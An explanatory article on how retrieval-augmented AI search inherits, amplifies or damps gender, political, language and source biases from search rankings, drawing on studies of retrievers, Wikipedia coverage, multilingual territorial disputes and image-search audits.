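# How retrieval carries the biases of search rankings into AI answers

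## How a language model answers from retrieved pages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a query and a language model writes its answer from them. This lets the model use text that is newer or more specialised than its training data. ChatGPT with search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with Google's ordinary links, both work this way. The answers depend on which pages a ranking system selects for the model, so researchers have asked whether the stereotypes and political leanings of web search carry over into the answers.

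The question "Who is a famous athlete?" has thousands of correct answers, including Serena Williams and LeBron James. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) built a test from open questions like this one. Theirs asks for an athlete "known for breaking multiple records", and Simone Biles is a possible answer. They chose such questions because a system can answer all of them correctly and still name men most of the time. That skew is visible only across many answers.

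### From question to citation

Language models don't search the web for every prompt. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The developer's instructions explain part of such gaps. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140, so most of the difference lies in the models. If a model answers the athlete question without searching, search rankings don't affect the answer, and any skew is the baseline bias of the generator, the language model that writes the answer. All six generators that Kim and colleagues tested named men more often than women when answering without searching.

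A model that searches has to write a query. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. It can draw on location and saved memories, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants may trigger a search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". Similarly, a user who has often talked about football may get footballers when asking for a famous athlete. Google calls its version "query fan-out". In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead the model to search both "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Those queries lead to pages with rather different views on herbicides, so using only one would bias the results before the model had read any of them. Amani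 and colleagues also found that later queries take more of their words from earlier results, so an early bias can affect the rest of the search.

The query then goes to a retriever, which scores and ranks documents from a corpus, the collection available to the system. On the open web, the corpus is so large that the first pass has to use a score that is quick to compute. Many systems then rerank the resulting shortlist with a slower model or a larger set of signals. A reranker may rank popular sites or recent pages higher, which can change who appears at the top. It cannot bring back a page that the first pass dropped, so if the shortlist holds forty pages about male footballers and two about gymnasts, the reranker can move the two gymnast pages up but cannot add others.

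Only a few of the ranked pages reach the model. In the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, a query returned an average of about 5 results on DeepSeek and 14 on ChatGPT. Ten sites supplied almost a third of the results of Grok's searches. Taking only the top few pages can also turn a mild preference in the ranking into a total one. If a ranking has five pages about men and five about women, but the top three are all about men, a system that takes three pages gets none about women.

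Software then places the text of these pages, or extracts from it, in the generator's input. OpenAI's *Web search* documents the developer version of ChatGPT's search tool. One setting controls how much of the search material reaches the model, and reasoning models can open a page and look for a passage in it. A profile that mentions Biles only in its ninth paragraph may contribute nothing if the extract stops at the third.

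The generator then writes the answer, drawing on more than the retrieved pages. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each against the pages. At least 15 to 20% of the claims were not supported by any page the search had returned. These claims probably came from the model's training, and they scored lowest for factual accuracy. So a generator can still answer "Michael Jordan" when given three pages about women.

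The citations, which come last, list only some of the pages the model read. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three to four, while Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of their answers. In later data from Amani and colleagues, between 14 and 53% of claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rested on pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. The cited pages also came from more popular sites than the returned pages as a whole. Judging a system by its citations therefore tends to make its sources seem more mainstream than they were.

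### Matching words and matching meanings

The cheap first score comes in two main kinds. Sparse retrieval counts shared words, and its standard formula is BM25:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ is the number of times the query word $t$ occurs in document $d$, and IDF is a weight that is larger for words that are rarer in the corpus. The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less to the score than the one before, and it lowers the scores of documents whose length $|d|$ is above average. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ set the strength of those two effects.

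Dense retrieval uses a model called an embedder to turn the query and each document into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It scores each document by how close its vector is to the query's, often measured by their dot product. Texts with similar meanings should have vectors that are close together, even if the texts share no words.

Suppose a large corpus contains these three sentences:

- "A famous athlete needs plenty of sleep."
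- "Simone Biles is a gymnast who has broken many records."
- "LeBron James is a basketball player who has broken many records."

For the question "Who is a famous athlete?", BM25 ranks the sentence about sleep first because it contains "famous" and "athlete". The sentences about Biles and James share only "who", "is" and "a" with the question, and BM25 gives such common words almost no weight. An embedder can rank these two sentences higher, since "gymnast" and "basketball player" are close in meaning to "athlete". But it still has to put one of them first, and nothing in the question favours either. Their order depends on small differences in how the embedder's training text used the word "athlete". If that text was mostly about men, James may well rank first, and in a system that retrieves only one page, he would be the only athlete in the generator's input.

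Dense retrievers also respond to the form of a text. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of documents that contained the same fact but differed in one surface feature. The retrievers preferred documents that were short, gave the fact early, repeated the name in the question or spelled it exactly as the question did. When a decoy combined several of these features but lacked the answer, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Although none of these preferences concerns gender or politics, they would favor pages about men in a corpus that described male athletes in short profiles full of names and female athletes in long features.

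Query writing can weaken such preferences. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase the queries and found that the average strength of these biases fell by 54% across six retrievers. The real reduction may be smaller, because they measured strength with a t-statistic, which divides the average preference by its uncertainty. They traced the fall to more variable scores, and extra noise lowers a t-statistic even if the average preference stays the same. The benefit also did not hold when several biases acted together.

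### Laboratory set-ups and deployed systems

Much of the evidence on stereotypes comes from laboratory versions of this pipeline. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) assembled 64,142 sentences, many of them blunt stereotypes, and treated each as a document. In their main tests, they used the test question and its context as the query and gave the generator the ten closest matches. They could then switch to a corpus containing only stereotypes and run the same questions again. Because only the documents changed, any change in the answers came from them. The setup is unrealistic, since few people's searches return ten sentences in a row like "women don't know how to drive".

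A deployed AI search system retrieves web pages and writes an answer with citations. Hardly anything in it stays fixed, because the model writes its own queries and a commercial index ranks the pages. Microsoft's *Web search* documentation, for example, shows that OpenAI models on its Azure cloud search through Bing. Google's guide for website owners links the AI features in Google Search to the company's core ranking systems. The Gemini app, however, can use a faster product called FastSearch, according to an exhibit from the US Department of Justice's antitrust case against Google. The exhibit links FastSearch to RankEmbed, a dense method that does well on common queries but can do poorly on rare ones. FastSearch also retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search and gives lower-quality results, according to a court ruling quoted by Search Engine Journal.

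An audit of Google's organic results, the ordinary ranked links, therefore doesn't show what Gemini read, and it is only a rough guide to AI Overviews. Google's *AI features and your website* says that AI Overviews and the more conversational AI Mode may use different models and techniques, and that both can show a wider set of links than a classic search.

Outside researchers also see only the question, the answer, the citations and sometimes a list of the pages consulted. OpenAI's developer tool now offers what the company describes as the complete list, but Strauss and colleagues suspected that the company's 2025 logs left pages out, because 7% of the citations from its GPT-4o models pointed to pages missing from the logs. The query, the index, the cut-off or the generator may have skewed a deployed system's answer, and researchers can seldom tell which from the answer alone.

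### Stereotypes, viewpoints and sources

The studies measure three different outcomes. One is stereotype bias, a systematic tendency to link a social group with a stereotyped trait or role when the evidence does not. In one question that Zhang and colleagues took from BBQ, a benchmark for this bias, a man and a woman were late for a board meeting, and the system has to identify the secretary. Nothing in the story indicates which of them it was, so the right answer is "unknown". A system that keeps choosing the woman shows stereotype bias.

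Viewpoint slant is a systematic tilt in documents or answers towards one side of a contested question, such as whether a higher minimum wage helps poor workers or puts them out of work. Source exposure is how often a system retrieves, cites or uses a given site or type of site.

Any of these can change without the others changing. If a system stops citing large newspapers on the minimum wage and starts citing small economics blogs that make the same arguments in the same proportions, its source exposure changes completely but its viewpoint slant stays the same. If it instead keeps citing one newspaper but moves from columns in favour of a rise to columns against, its slant changes, but a count of sites would not show this. Neither change has to affect its answer about the secretary.

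*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing and found that the AI engines favoured less popular sites. This finding is about exposure, so the politics of the answers could have moved either way or not at all. It is compatible with Amani and colleagues' finding that citations lean towards popular sites, because they compared the cited pages with other pages the same system had retrieved, not with the results of ordinary search engines.

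The athlete question doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. A system that names men eight times in ten has not linked women with any trait. Kim and colleagues note that their measure counts whom the answers name and does not test for stereotyped associations. They suggest that developers have trained models against stereotypes about pronouns and occupations but not against a skew in the famous people the models name. If so, a model could do well on a stereotype benchmark and still name mostly men when asked about athletes.

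### Inheritance, amplification and damping

A bias in the retrieved documents can be inherited, amplified or damped in the answers. Inheritance means the answers are biased in the same direction as the documents and by about the same amount. Amplification means the answers are more biased than a stated comparison, and damping means they are less biased. The comparison may be the documents or the generator's baseline, and this choice can determine whether the same answers count as amplified or damped.

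Kim and colleagues measure gender bias as the share of texts about women minus the share about men, and political bias as the share of conservative texts minus the share of liberal ones. On both measures, zero means equal shares. A score of −1 means that every text is about men on the gender measure, or that every text is liberal on the political one.

| Generator and topic | Top retrieved documents | Generator alone | Generator with retrieval |
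|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, gender | −0.25 | −0.52 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, politics | −0.43 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, politics | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.25 |

On gender, Llama with retrieval was more skewed than either the documents or Llama alone. On politics, retrieval made Llama's answers less liberal than they were without it, but still slightly more liberal than the documents. Retrieval strengthened Gemma's political lean, though its answers still leaned much less than the documents did.

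Llama's score of −0.50 on politics looks as if it was largely inherited from the retriever's bias, but the two numbers may be similar by chance. A better test is to change the documents and see whether the answers change with them. Kim and colleagues did this and fitted a straight line between retriever bias and answer bias.

Zhang and colleagues write that retrieval amplifies bias, meaning that a model gives more biased answers with retrieval than without it. On gender questions with no clear answer, Llama 3 8B Instruct's stereotyped answers exceeded its counter-stereotyped ones by about 6 percentage points without retrieval and 15 when every document in the corpus carried a stereotype. Even then, its answers were far less one-sided than the documents.

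### What counts as unbiased

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the world's well-known athletes are men, that 75% of web pages about athletes are about men, and that 90% of the pages a retriever ranks highest are about men. If 60% of the athletes in an answer are men, the answer matches the world. At 75% it reproduces an imbalance in what people have written, and at 90% ranking has added to that imbalance. A better retriever could remove the last 15 points, but its results would match the world only if it deliberately favoured pages about women, which some people would call a correction and others a new bias. A study that measures only the answers cannot separate these cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even the retriever's share in the table above includes any skew already in the corpus.

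The studies also use different standards for what counts as "unbiased". Kim and colleagues set zero bias at equal shares, so in the invented example they would count a system that named men 60% of the time as biased, while someone who wanted answers to reflect real-world shares would not. Zhang and colleagues judge answers by the evidence given to the model. The correct answer is "unknown" if the text does not settle the question, and the man or the woman, whichever the text supports, if it does.

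Equal shares are easy to defend for questions about athletes, where either answer is correct and a system can vary them without making its answers worse. They are harder to defend for a political dispute in which most of the evidence supports one side, because an even split would misstate what researchers know. Real-world shares require a count, and there is no register of famous athletes. Fame comes partly from coverage, so a researcher who estimated it from web pages would build the imbalance under study into the standard used to measure it.

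## Who writes the web, and whose language reaches the answer

Nobody keeps a census of the people who write web pages, so most figures on authorship come from Wikipedia. Pew Research Center (2026) lists Wikipedia among the top sources in Google's search results and notes that developers train language models on it. Gaps in Wikipedia can therefore reach an AI answer through retrieval or through the model's training.

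### Wikipedia's editors and their subjects

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, surveys active editors every two years. In the latest results as of March 2025, 80% of editors identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025). Editors could pick more than one category, and 4% preferred not to say. In the United States, women's share has stayed around 16 to 18%. The foundation sent out its next survey on 16 April 2026. It planned to sample editors from separate groups and weight their replies, according to its *Community Insights 2026*, but had not begun the analysis by June.

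The result depends on who counts as an editor. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, tallied replies to a different survey of readers and contributors and found a somewhat more even gender ratio. That survey reached a different population and the tally was unweighted, so it does not refute the 14% figure.

In June 2024, about 20% of English Wikipedia's biographies were about women. On Czech Wikipedia the share is 18.4%, according to Wikimedia Czech Republic's *Women Shape Wikipedia. Join Women's Month on Wikipedia 2026* (2026). These figures are counts of articles, so sampling error isn't a concern, but they don't show how much of the gap editors cause. Wikipedia's rules require published sources, and Georgetown University (2025) points out that those sources have historically left women out. An editor who wants to write about a 1930s chemist can't do much if no newspaper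 or journal profiled her.

Whether Wikipedia underrepresents women is easier to judge by comparing its biographies with a list of people who might deserve one. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study in which David Alvarez-Ponce and Niveda Iyengar listed 2,104 female and 3,721 male biology professors at leading US research universities and checked which had a Wikipedia page. Women were significantly less likely than men to have one until 2018, but 25% more likely by 2024. Volunteers seem to have caused much of the change, because editors affiliated with Women in Red, a project that writes biographies of women, created 78 of the 163 women's pages added since 2015.

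The women with pages had fewer publications and shorter careers than the men with pages, which Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar take as a sign that men now face a higher standard. The difference could also arise if female professors have shorter careers in general. But then an equal standard would have given pages to a smaller proportion of women than men, and the proportion of women with pages was larger.

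A survey of 1,839 professors in Germany found a similar advantage for women in science and engineering and no difference in other fields. It did not track changes over time.

Even so, a search for biologists would not necessarily return mostly women. Women made up 36% of the professors on the US list. If each woman is 25% more likely than a man to have a page, women have about 41% of the pages, and a system that picked pages at random would still name a man most of the time. This is a bias against women if the standard is equal shares, but it slightly favours them relative to their share of the profession.

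The gaps between languages are larger. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2026) describes English Wikipedia as predominantly the work of men from North America and Western Europe. By its figures, Hindi Wikipedia has 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, or about 270 per million. By the same calculation, Bengali has about 650 per million and Swahili about 800. English Wikipedia has about seven million articles, and English is by far the most common language on the web. If someone asks in Hindi about a minor treaty, even a perfect retriever may have no Hindi page to find.

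### Whether popular pages become more popular

Ranking can add to such imbalances if it favours pages that are already well known. PageRank, the formula on which Google built its early rankings, scores a page by the links that point to it:

$$PR(p_i)=d+(1-d)\sum_{j}\frac{PR(p_j)}{c_j}$$

The sum runs over the pages $p_j$ that link to page $p_i$, and $c_j$ is the number of links on page $p_j$. The score reflects how often someone would land on the page if they clicked links at random but jumped to a random page with probability $d$. Links from high-scoring pages count for more.

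In *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, Cho and Roy (2004) argued that ranking pages by their links favors pages that are already popular. People find a page through a search engine, some of them link to it, and the new links push it higher. Pages that start at the bottom tend to stay there because few people see them. Cho and Roy downloaded 154 websites twice, seven months apart, and compared the number of links pointing to each of the 7.8 million pages that appeared in both copies. The 20% of pages with the most links at the start gained over 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none.

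Whether the top fifth's lead grew depends on how many links it already had. If it had held 90% of the old links, gaining 70% of the new ones would have shrunk its share. Cho and Roy found that the top fifth increased its lead over the bottom 60%, but the pages just below the top fifth grew faster than it did in proportion to their size.

The download also couldn't show that search engines were responsible, since well-known pages would attract links without them. So Cho and Roy compared two theoretical models, one in which people find pages only by following links and one in which they find them only through a search engine. A new page took 60 times as long to become popular in the search-only model.

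Two years later, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested this kind of model against traffic data. Let $k$ be the number of links to a page and $t$ its traffic. If people only followed links, traffic would rise in proportion to $k$. To predict what search would do, the researchers combined three relationships that they had estimated from data. A page's PageRank $p$ is roughly proportional to its links, its position $r$ in the ranking varies as $p^{-1.1}$, and the chance of a click on position $r$ varies as $r^{-1.6}$. Together these give

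$$t\propto r^{-1.6}\propto\left(p^{-1.1}\right)^{-1.6}\approx k^{1.8}$$

A site with ten times as many links as another would get ten times the traffic from people following links, but about 60 times the traffic from people using search.

The researchers then looked up the links and traffic of 28,164 sites. Over much of the range, traffic rose roughly as $k^{0.8}$, where $k$ is the number of links, so a site with ten times the links got only about six times the traffic. This advantage for popular sites was smaller than either model predicted.

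Fortunato and colleagues attribute this to the variety of people's searches. The simple model ranks every page on the web in one list, but a real query matches only a small fraction of them. Suppose a query matches one page in a thousand. Even the thousandth most popular page on the web will probably rank at or near the top if it matches, because few of the 999 pages above it will match too. In the researchers' simulation, the thousand most popular pages all had about the same chance of a click. When they ran it with the range of result counts that real queries produce, the curve closely followed the traffic data.

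The traffic figures came from people who had installed a browser toolbar, and they include visits that had nothing to do with search. They also describe a single period, so they don't contradict Cho and Roy's finding about where new links went. They do undermine the prediction that search sends traffic overwhelmingly to the top. The explanation is weaker where it assumes that popular pages match no more queries than obscure ones. Wikipedia, for example, is both heavily linked and relevant to queries on almost any subject.

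If the explanation holds for AI search, the wording of a query matters a lot. "Who is a famous athlete?" matches a huge number of pages, so a few popular sites can fill every place in the generator's input. A query about gymnasts who broke records at one Olympics matches far fewer, which gives small sites a better chance. Models that break a question into several narrow queries might therefore draw on less popular sites than a person would find with one broad query. This may partly explain why *Source Coverage and Citation Bias* found that AI search engines favour less popular sites than Google and Bing do.

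Language narrows a search in much the same way. Few pages match a query in Swahili, so a Swahili page with hardly any links can still rank near the top. It loses that advantage when a system searches in English or in several languages at once.

### Why a language goes missing from an answer

Suppose someone asks a question in Swahili and every source in the answer is in English. There may be hardly any Swahili text on the subject, or the retriever may have ranked plenty of Swahili pages below the English ones. The generator may also have received Swahili pages and not used them. In a deployed system, the model may have translated the question before searching, which would make the search unlikely to find Swahili pages. More Swahili writing would help with a shortage, but it would do little if the generator doesn't use the Swahili pages it receives.

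To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know what the corpus contained, what the retriever returned and what the answer used. Most audits record only the last. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, built a laboratory test called BordIRlines that covers all three. It takes its questions from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), a collection about 251 disputed territories in 49 languages. One of the territories is Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco also claims. The researchers ask the model whose territory it is, in English and in the claimants' languages. If the model answers "Spain" in Spanish and "Morocco" in Arabic, it is favouring the claimant whose language the question is in.

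For each question, a retriever chose ten paragraphs from Wikipedia articles about the territory and the countries that claim it. In one version of the test, it could use only articles in the language of the question. In another, it could also use articles in English and in the other claimants' languages.

When several languages were available, paragraphs in the language of the question were 1.29 times more likely to be chosen with OpenAI's embedder and 1.64 times with an open model called M3. OpenAI's embedder also returned about 1.7 times as many English paragraphs as M3 did. Both embedders searched the same articles for the same questions, so a shortage of text cannot explain that difference.

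This may help reconcile two smaller experiments from 2024 that Li and colleagues summarise. Wu and colleagues found a preference for English documents, while Sharma and colleagues found a preference for documents in the language of the question. A system can have both preferences, and which is stronger can depend on the embedder.

The researchers also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to cite the paragraphs it used. Comparing its citations with the paragraphs it received shows whether it favoured a language beyond what the retriever had already done:

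| Language of the question | Share of retrieved paragraphs in that language | Share of citations to that language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Korean | 54.7% | 28.5% |
| Traditional Chinese | 34.1% | 44.9% |

For English questions, almost all the retrieved paragraphs were in English, so the generator had little else to cite. This may be because English articles are longer or because the embedder ranked them higher. For Korean questions, more than half of the retrieved paragraphs were in Korean, but GPT-4o mostly cited paragraphs in other languages. For Traditional Chinese questions, it cited Traditional Chinese paragraphs more often than their share of the retrieved paragraphs would suggest.

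GPT-4o may have passed over the Korean paragraphs because they weren't useful. By the strict standard Li and colleagues used, only 21.5% of all the retrieved paragraphs directly discussed the territory's status. The gap could count as a preference for one language over another only if the paragraphs were equally relevant in every language.

Among languages with less text online, the share of GPT-4o's cited paragraphs that were in the language of the question ranged from 0% to 100%, compared with about 20% to 60% among better-supported languages. Some of this spread is probably noise, because the test has 720 questions in 49 languages, an average of about 15 per language, and languages that few claimants speak will have fewer.

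### Whether the answer follows the documents

Li and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that retrieved text can change an answer. When they asked a question in one claimant's language and supplied documents in another, the usual geopolitical bias reversed, which means the language of the documents mattered more than the language of the question.

On Crimea, for example, GPT-4o-mini favoured Russia's claim when it answered without documents. When it was given the retrieved paragraphs, which mostly supported Ukraine, it consistently chose Ukraine.

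The retrieved documents don't always determine the answer. In one test on the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim, the retriever returned the same neutral English paragraph for questions in every language. GPT-4o used it to support Vietnam's claim when asked in Vietnamese and China's when asked in Simplified Chinese.

Models usually answered more consistently across languages when they were given documents in several languages. Without retrieval, Cohere's Command-R scored 64.2 out of 100 on how often it gave the same answer to a question asked in different languages. Its score rose to 74.3 with documents in the language of the question and to 78.7 with documents in several languages. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 78.6 to 71.7 when it read only documents in the language of the question, as one would expect if each group of speakers gets its own set of articles. With documents in several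 languages, its geopolitical bias almost disappeared, dropping from 23.6 to 0.9 on the researchers' scale.

The most consistent set-up retrieved only English documents, whatever the language of the question. A system can score well on consistency without being balanced, by giving everyone the view found in English Wikipedia, which is the skew that critics of English-language dominance worry about. The score is more useful alongside a record of whose documents produced the agreement.

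### Copilot, Google and Baidu

Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot the same questions in several languages before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. According to Yang's summary in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Copilot relied on professional news outlets, and English-language sources based in the UK and US dominated in every language tested. Deliberate disinformation was rare, but Copilot often misreported what its news sources had written or credited the wrong source.

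Taiwan's press covers its elections extensively in Chinese, so a lack of text is a poor explanation for the sources cited in answers to questions in Chinese. Copilot may have searched in English, Bing may have ranked British and American outlets higher, or the generator may have cited those outlets over others it had been given, but the citations alone are not enough to tell which.

The American tilt also appears outside Taiwan and in tools other than Copilot. Yang describes an audit by Li and Sinnamon (2024), who collected over 1,000 answers to 48 questions of public interest from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity. US commercial and news sites dominated the sources. In Yang's own data from spring 2025, the most cited news site was the Indian indiatimes.com for Google's models, Reuters for OpenAI's and the BBC for Perplexity's. All three sites publish in English, so a count by country can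 look more varied than a count by language.

Google's AI Overviews behaved quite differently from Copilot when the language changed. In June and July 2026, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026, *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*) ran 500 real English queries from Bing's logs, along with machine translations into Chinese, on Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu. Google showed an AI overview for about 97% of the English queries and 98% of the Chinese ones. Baidu showed one for 82% of the Chinese queries but only 4% of the English ones, too few to compare.

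Google's overviews cited 2,843 different sites for the Chinese queries, and only 179 of these also appeared for the English versions. Some of the difference arises because the Chinese and English Wikipedias count as two sites. The researchers also had no estimate of how much the list would change if they reran or reworded the same queries. Even so, a 6% overlap is very small, which makes it unlikely that the system falls back on the same English pages for everyone.

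Searching in another language does not always bring up sources from another country. The website of the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, was among the sites Google cited most often for Chinese queries. A Chinese reader can therefore get an answer in Chinese based on American medical advice, which may be excellent on pancreatitis but of little use for learning how to see a doctor in Chengdu.

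Baidu's 410 Chinese overviews cited far fewer sites, 443 in all, and the most cited were largely Baidu's own, including its encyclopedia, Baidu Baike. The researchers also report that a single site supplied 27.1% of Baidu's citations, which conflicts with their statement that they counted each site at most once per overview. Under that rule, no site could have supplied more than 410 of the 6,154 citations, or 6.7%. The 27.1% may include repeated citations. The count of 443 sites is safer evidence of concentration because repeats would not affect it.

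Google's Chinese overviews drew on thousands of other sites for the same queries, so neither a shortage of Chinese text nor a bias against Chinese explains why Baidu's own sites are so prominent. Baidu may rank its own pages higher, or its index may cover them better. The researchers worked from Milan, so users in China may see different results.

The answers differed less than the sources did. The researchers compared the texts with an embedding model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The median similarity was 0.79 between Google's Chinese and English answers and 0.81 between Google's and Baidu's Chinese answers. These scores mostly reflect that the answers were about the same subject. "Ceuta belongs to Spain" and "Ceuta belongs to Morocco" would probably score as similar too, even though they contradict each other. The model also processed only the beginning of long answers.

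The number of sources per answer varies between studies. In a small set of paired prompts, Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, counted an average of 11.6 citations from Google for English prompts and 7.5 for Chinese ones, while ChatGPT gave slightly more for Chinese. The Baidu audit found the reverse for Google, with 16.7 sites per English overview and 18.6 per Chinese one. The two studies used different prompts and counting methods.

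Translated queries also leave out much of what people in China would ask. The Baidu audit's sample included queries about the average salary of a teacher in Texas and the weather in Oregon in May. English sources are a natural choice for both, so a preference for them would be weak evidence of how a system treats Chinese-language sources. A fairer test would use questions written by Chinese speakers about places and people that the Chinese press covers well.

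## Audits of search engines for stereotypes and political slant

The choice of queries matters just as much in audits of conventional search engines, where researchers send a fixed set of queries, save the results and score them for some kind of bias. Most of the audits below predate AI search, but they measured the kind of ranking that now helps decide which pages a language model reads.

### How an audit works

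In *Search as News Curator*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) audited Top Stories, the box of news links that Google puts on many results pages. Every day from 30 October to 30 November 2017, they picked hard-news stories from Google's list of trending searches and chose one popular query for each. A program ran each query once a minute for 24 hours and saved the three articles in the box. It searched from a server in Ohio, without a Google account or search history, so that past searches could not affect the results. The researchers collected 6,302 links from 188 different queries and looked up the political leaning of the outlets behind them.

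Search results vary even when nothing about the searcher changes, so it matters that audits repeat their queries. For *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026) had 20 copies of a program send the same query at the same time from each of 11 locations, which let them separate differences between places from chance. Rankings also change over months. Penn Law's *Search Engines and the Future of Media Markets* found that Google's large revisions of its ranking system, called "core updates", can change how concentrated the news market is, with different effects in different countries. An audit therefore measures one search engine at one time. For example, Top Stories had grown from three links to ten by the time Trielli and Diakopoulos published.

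An outside researcher cannot list the pages the engine could have returned. If nine of the top ten results lean left, the index may hold mostly left-leaning pages on the subject, or the ranking may have pushed the right-leaning ones down. Researchers also have to guess what people type. Trielli and Diakopoulos had Google's list of popular queries to choose from, but they skipped any that didn't bring up the story they were following.

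Some researchers instead recruit volunteers and collect results from their browsers. Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results*, did this with a fixed set of political queries and found that the results differed by query type, person and date. Results collected this way are closer to what people see, but differences between them are harder to explain because volunteers can differ in location, search history and much else.

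### Men and women in image results

Most gender audits use image search, where coders can count men and women. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compares the share of women in Google's image results with US employment statistics. The researchers downloaded the top 100 images for each of 96 occupations in July 2013, and three crowd workers labelled each image. The researchers dropped occupations that were hard to label, which left 45. Many of the firefighters, for example, were dark silhouettes, and most pictures of hairdressers also showed a client.

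Women were somewhat less common in the images than in the jobs themselves. For an occupation in which half the workers are women, Kay and colleagues' model predicts that about 45% of the images show women (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%), although their coefficient implies 43.5%. They also tested whether the images exaggerated gender imbalances, so that a job with 75% men would have more than 75% men in its images. A curve that allowed for this fitted the data better than one that didn't, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06).

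The Pew Research Center later used image-recognition software to audit image search results for more than 100 occupations. According to Valley News, the first man usually appeared in the second image on the page, while the first woman often didn't appear until the fourth. A random order could produce a similar gap. If a quarter of the pictures show women, the first woman will appear in fourth place on average and the first man in first or second. To show that ranking adds a bias, researchers would have to compare the images at the top of the page with all the images that match the query.

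Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, studied Google Images results for "person". This query has a much simpler standard than occupations, which each need their own employment statistics, because about half of all people are women. A research assistant used a VPN, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, to search in each country's main language and counted the men and women in the first 100 images. The VPN worked in 37 countries in August 2021. A different assistant reached 52 countries that November, and the two rounds together covered 58. In the second round, about 90% of the images in Hungary and Turkey showed men, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland and 30% in Belgium.

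Countries with more gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index, tended to have more men in their search results. Inequality accounted for 22% of the variation between countries in the first round and 25% in the second. The scores were fairly unstable, though, with a correlation of only 0.60 between August and November among countries in both rounds.

The link with inequality could arise even if the ranking is neutral, because people in less equal countries may publish more pictures of men, and the search results would reflect that imbalance. Countries that share a language also share many web pages, so the 52 countries provide less evidence than 52 independent samples would.

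In the newest of these audits, Rohrbach and colleagues searched Google Images in August 2023 for members of 84 parliamentary chambers in 56 countries and used Amazon's face-recognition software to count the men and women. Women made up 29.2% of the people in images for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, compared with an average of 26.7% of parliamentary seats worldwide. They were significantly underrepresented in the results for 20 chambers, including the US Senate, and overrepresented for 21. Overall, Google's results roughly matched women's real share of seats, though they were heavily biased against women if the standard is equal numbers of women and men.

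Google's image results match the share of women in parliament more closely on average than for individual parliaments. When the researchers repeated the audit in 11 countries in March 2024, each additional percentage point of women in a parliament was associated with an increase of only half a point in the share of women in the images. Google's results may therefore understate how much parliaments differ in their share of women. But software that classifies gender in the images would have the same effect if it sometimes mistook men for women or women for men.

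The audits suggest that the skew depends on the query. In some countries, results for "person" were far from any real-world count. Women were underrepresented by about 5 points in results for occupations but, on average, not in results for parliaments.

These numbers may overstate the bias in what a language model retrieves, which is mostly text. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Online images amplify gender bias* that the growing number of images online makes gender bias significantly worse. Text about carpenters may name fewer men than a page of photographs shows, or may not mention gender at all.

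### What skewed results do to judgments

Vlasceanu and Amodio also tested whether skewed results affect the people who see them. They made mock pages of Google image results for four jobs that few Americans know, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and chandler (a candle maker). In one experiment, 130 people saw pages with 90% men for some of the jobs and pages with equal numbers of men and women for others.

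Participants judged a woman more likely than a man to do the job in 31% of cases after seeing a page of results with mostly men, and in 58% of cases after seeing a balanced page. They then saw photographs of a male and a female applicant and had to hire one. They chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after the balanced pages.

Two further experiments compared pages that were 90% men with pages that were 70% women, and the results were in the same direction. The three experiments had 395 participants, but the 137 people in the second one made no hiring choice, so the evidence on hiring comes from the other 258.

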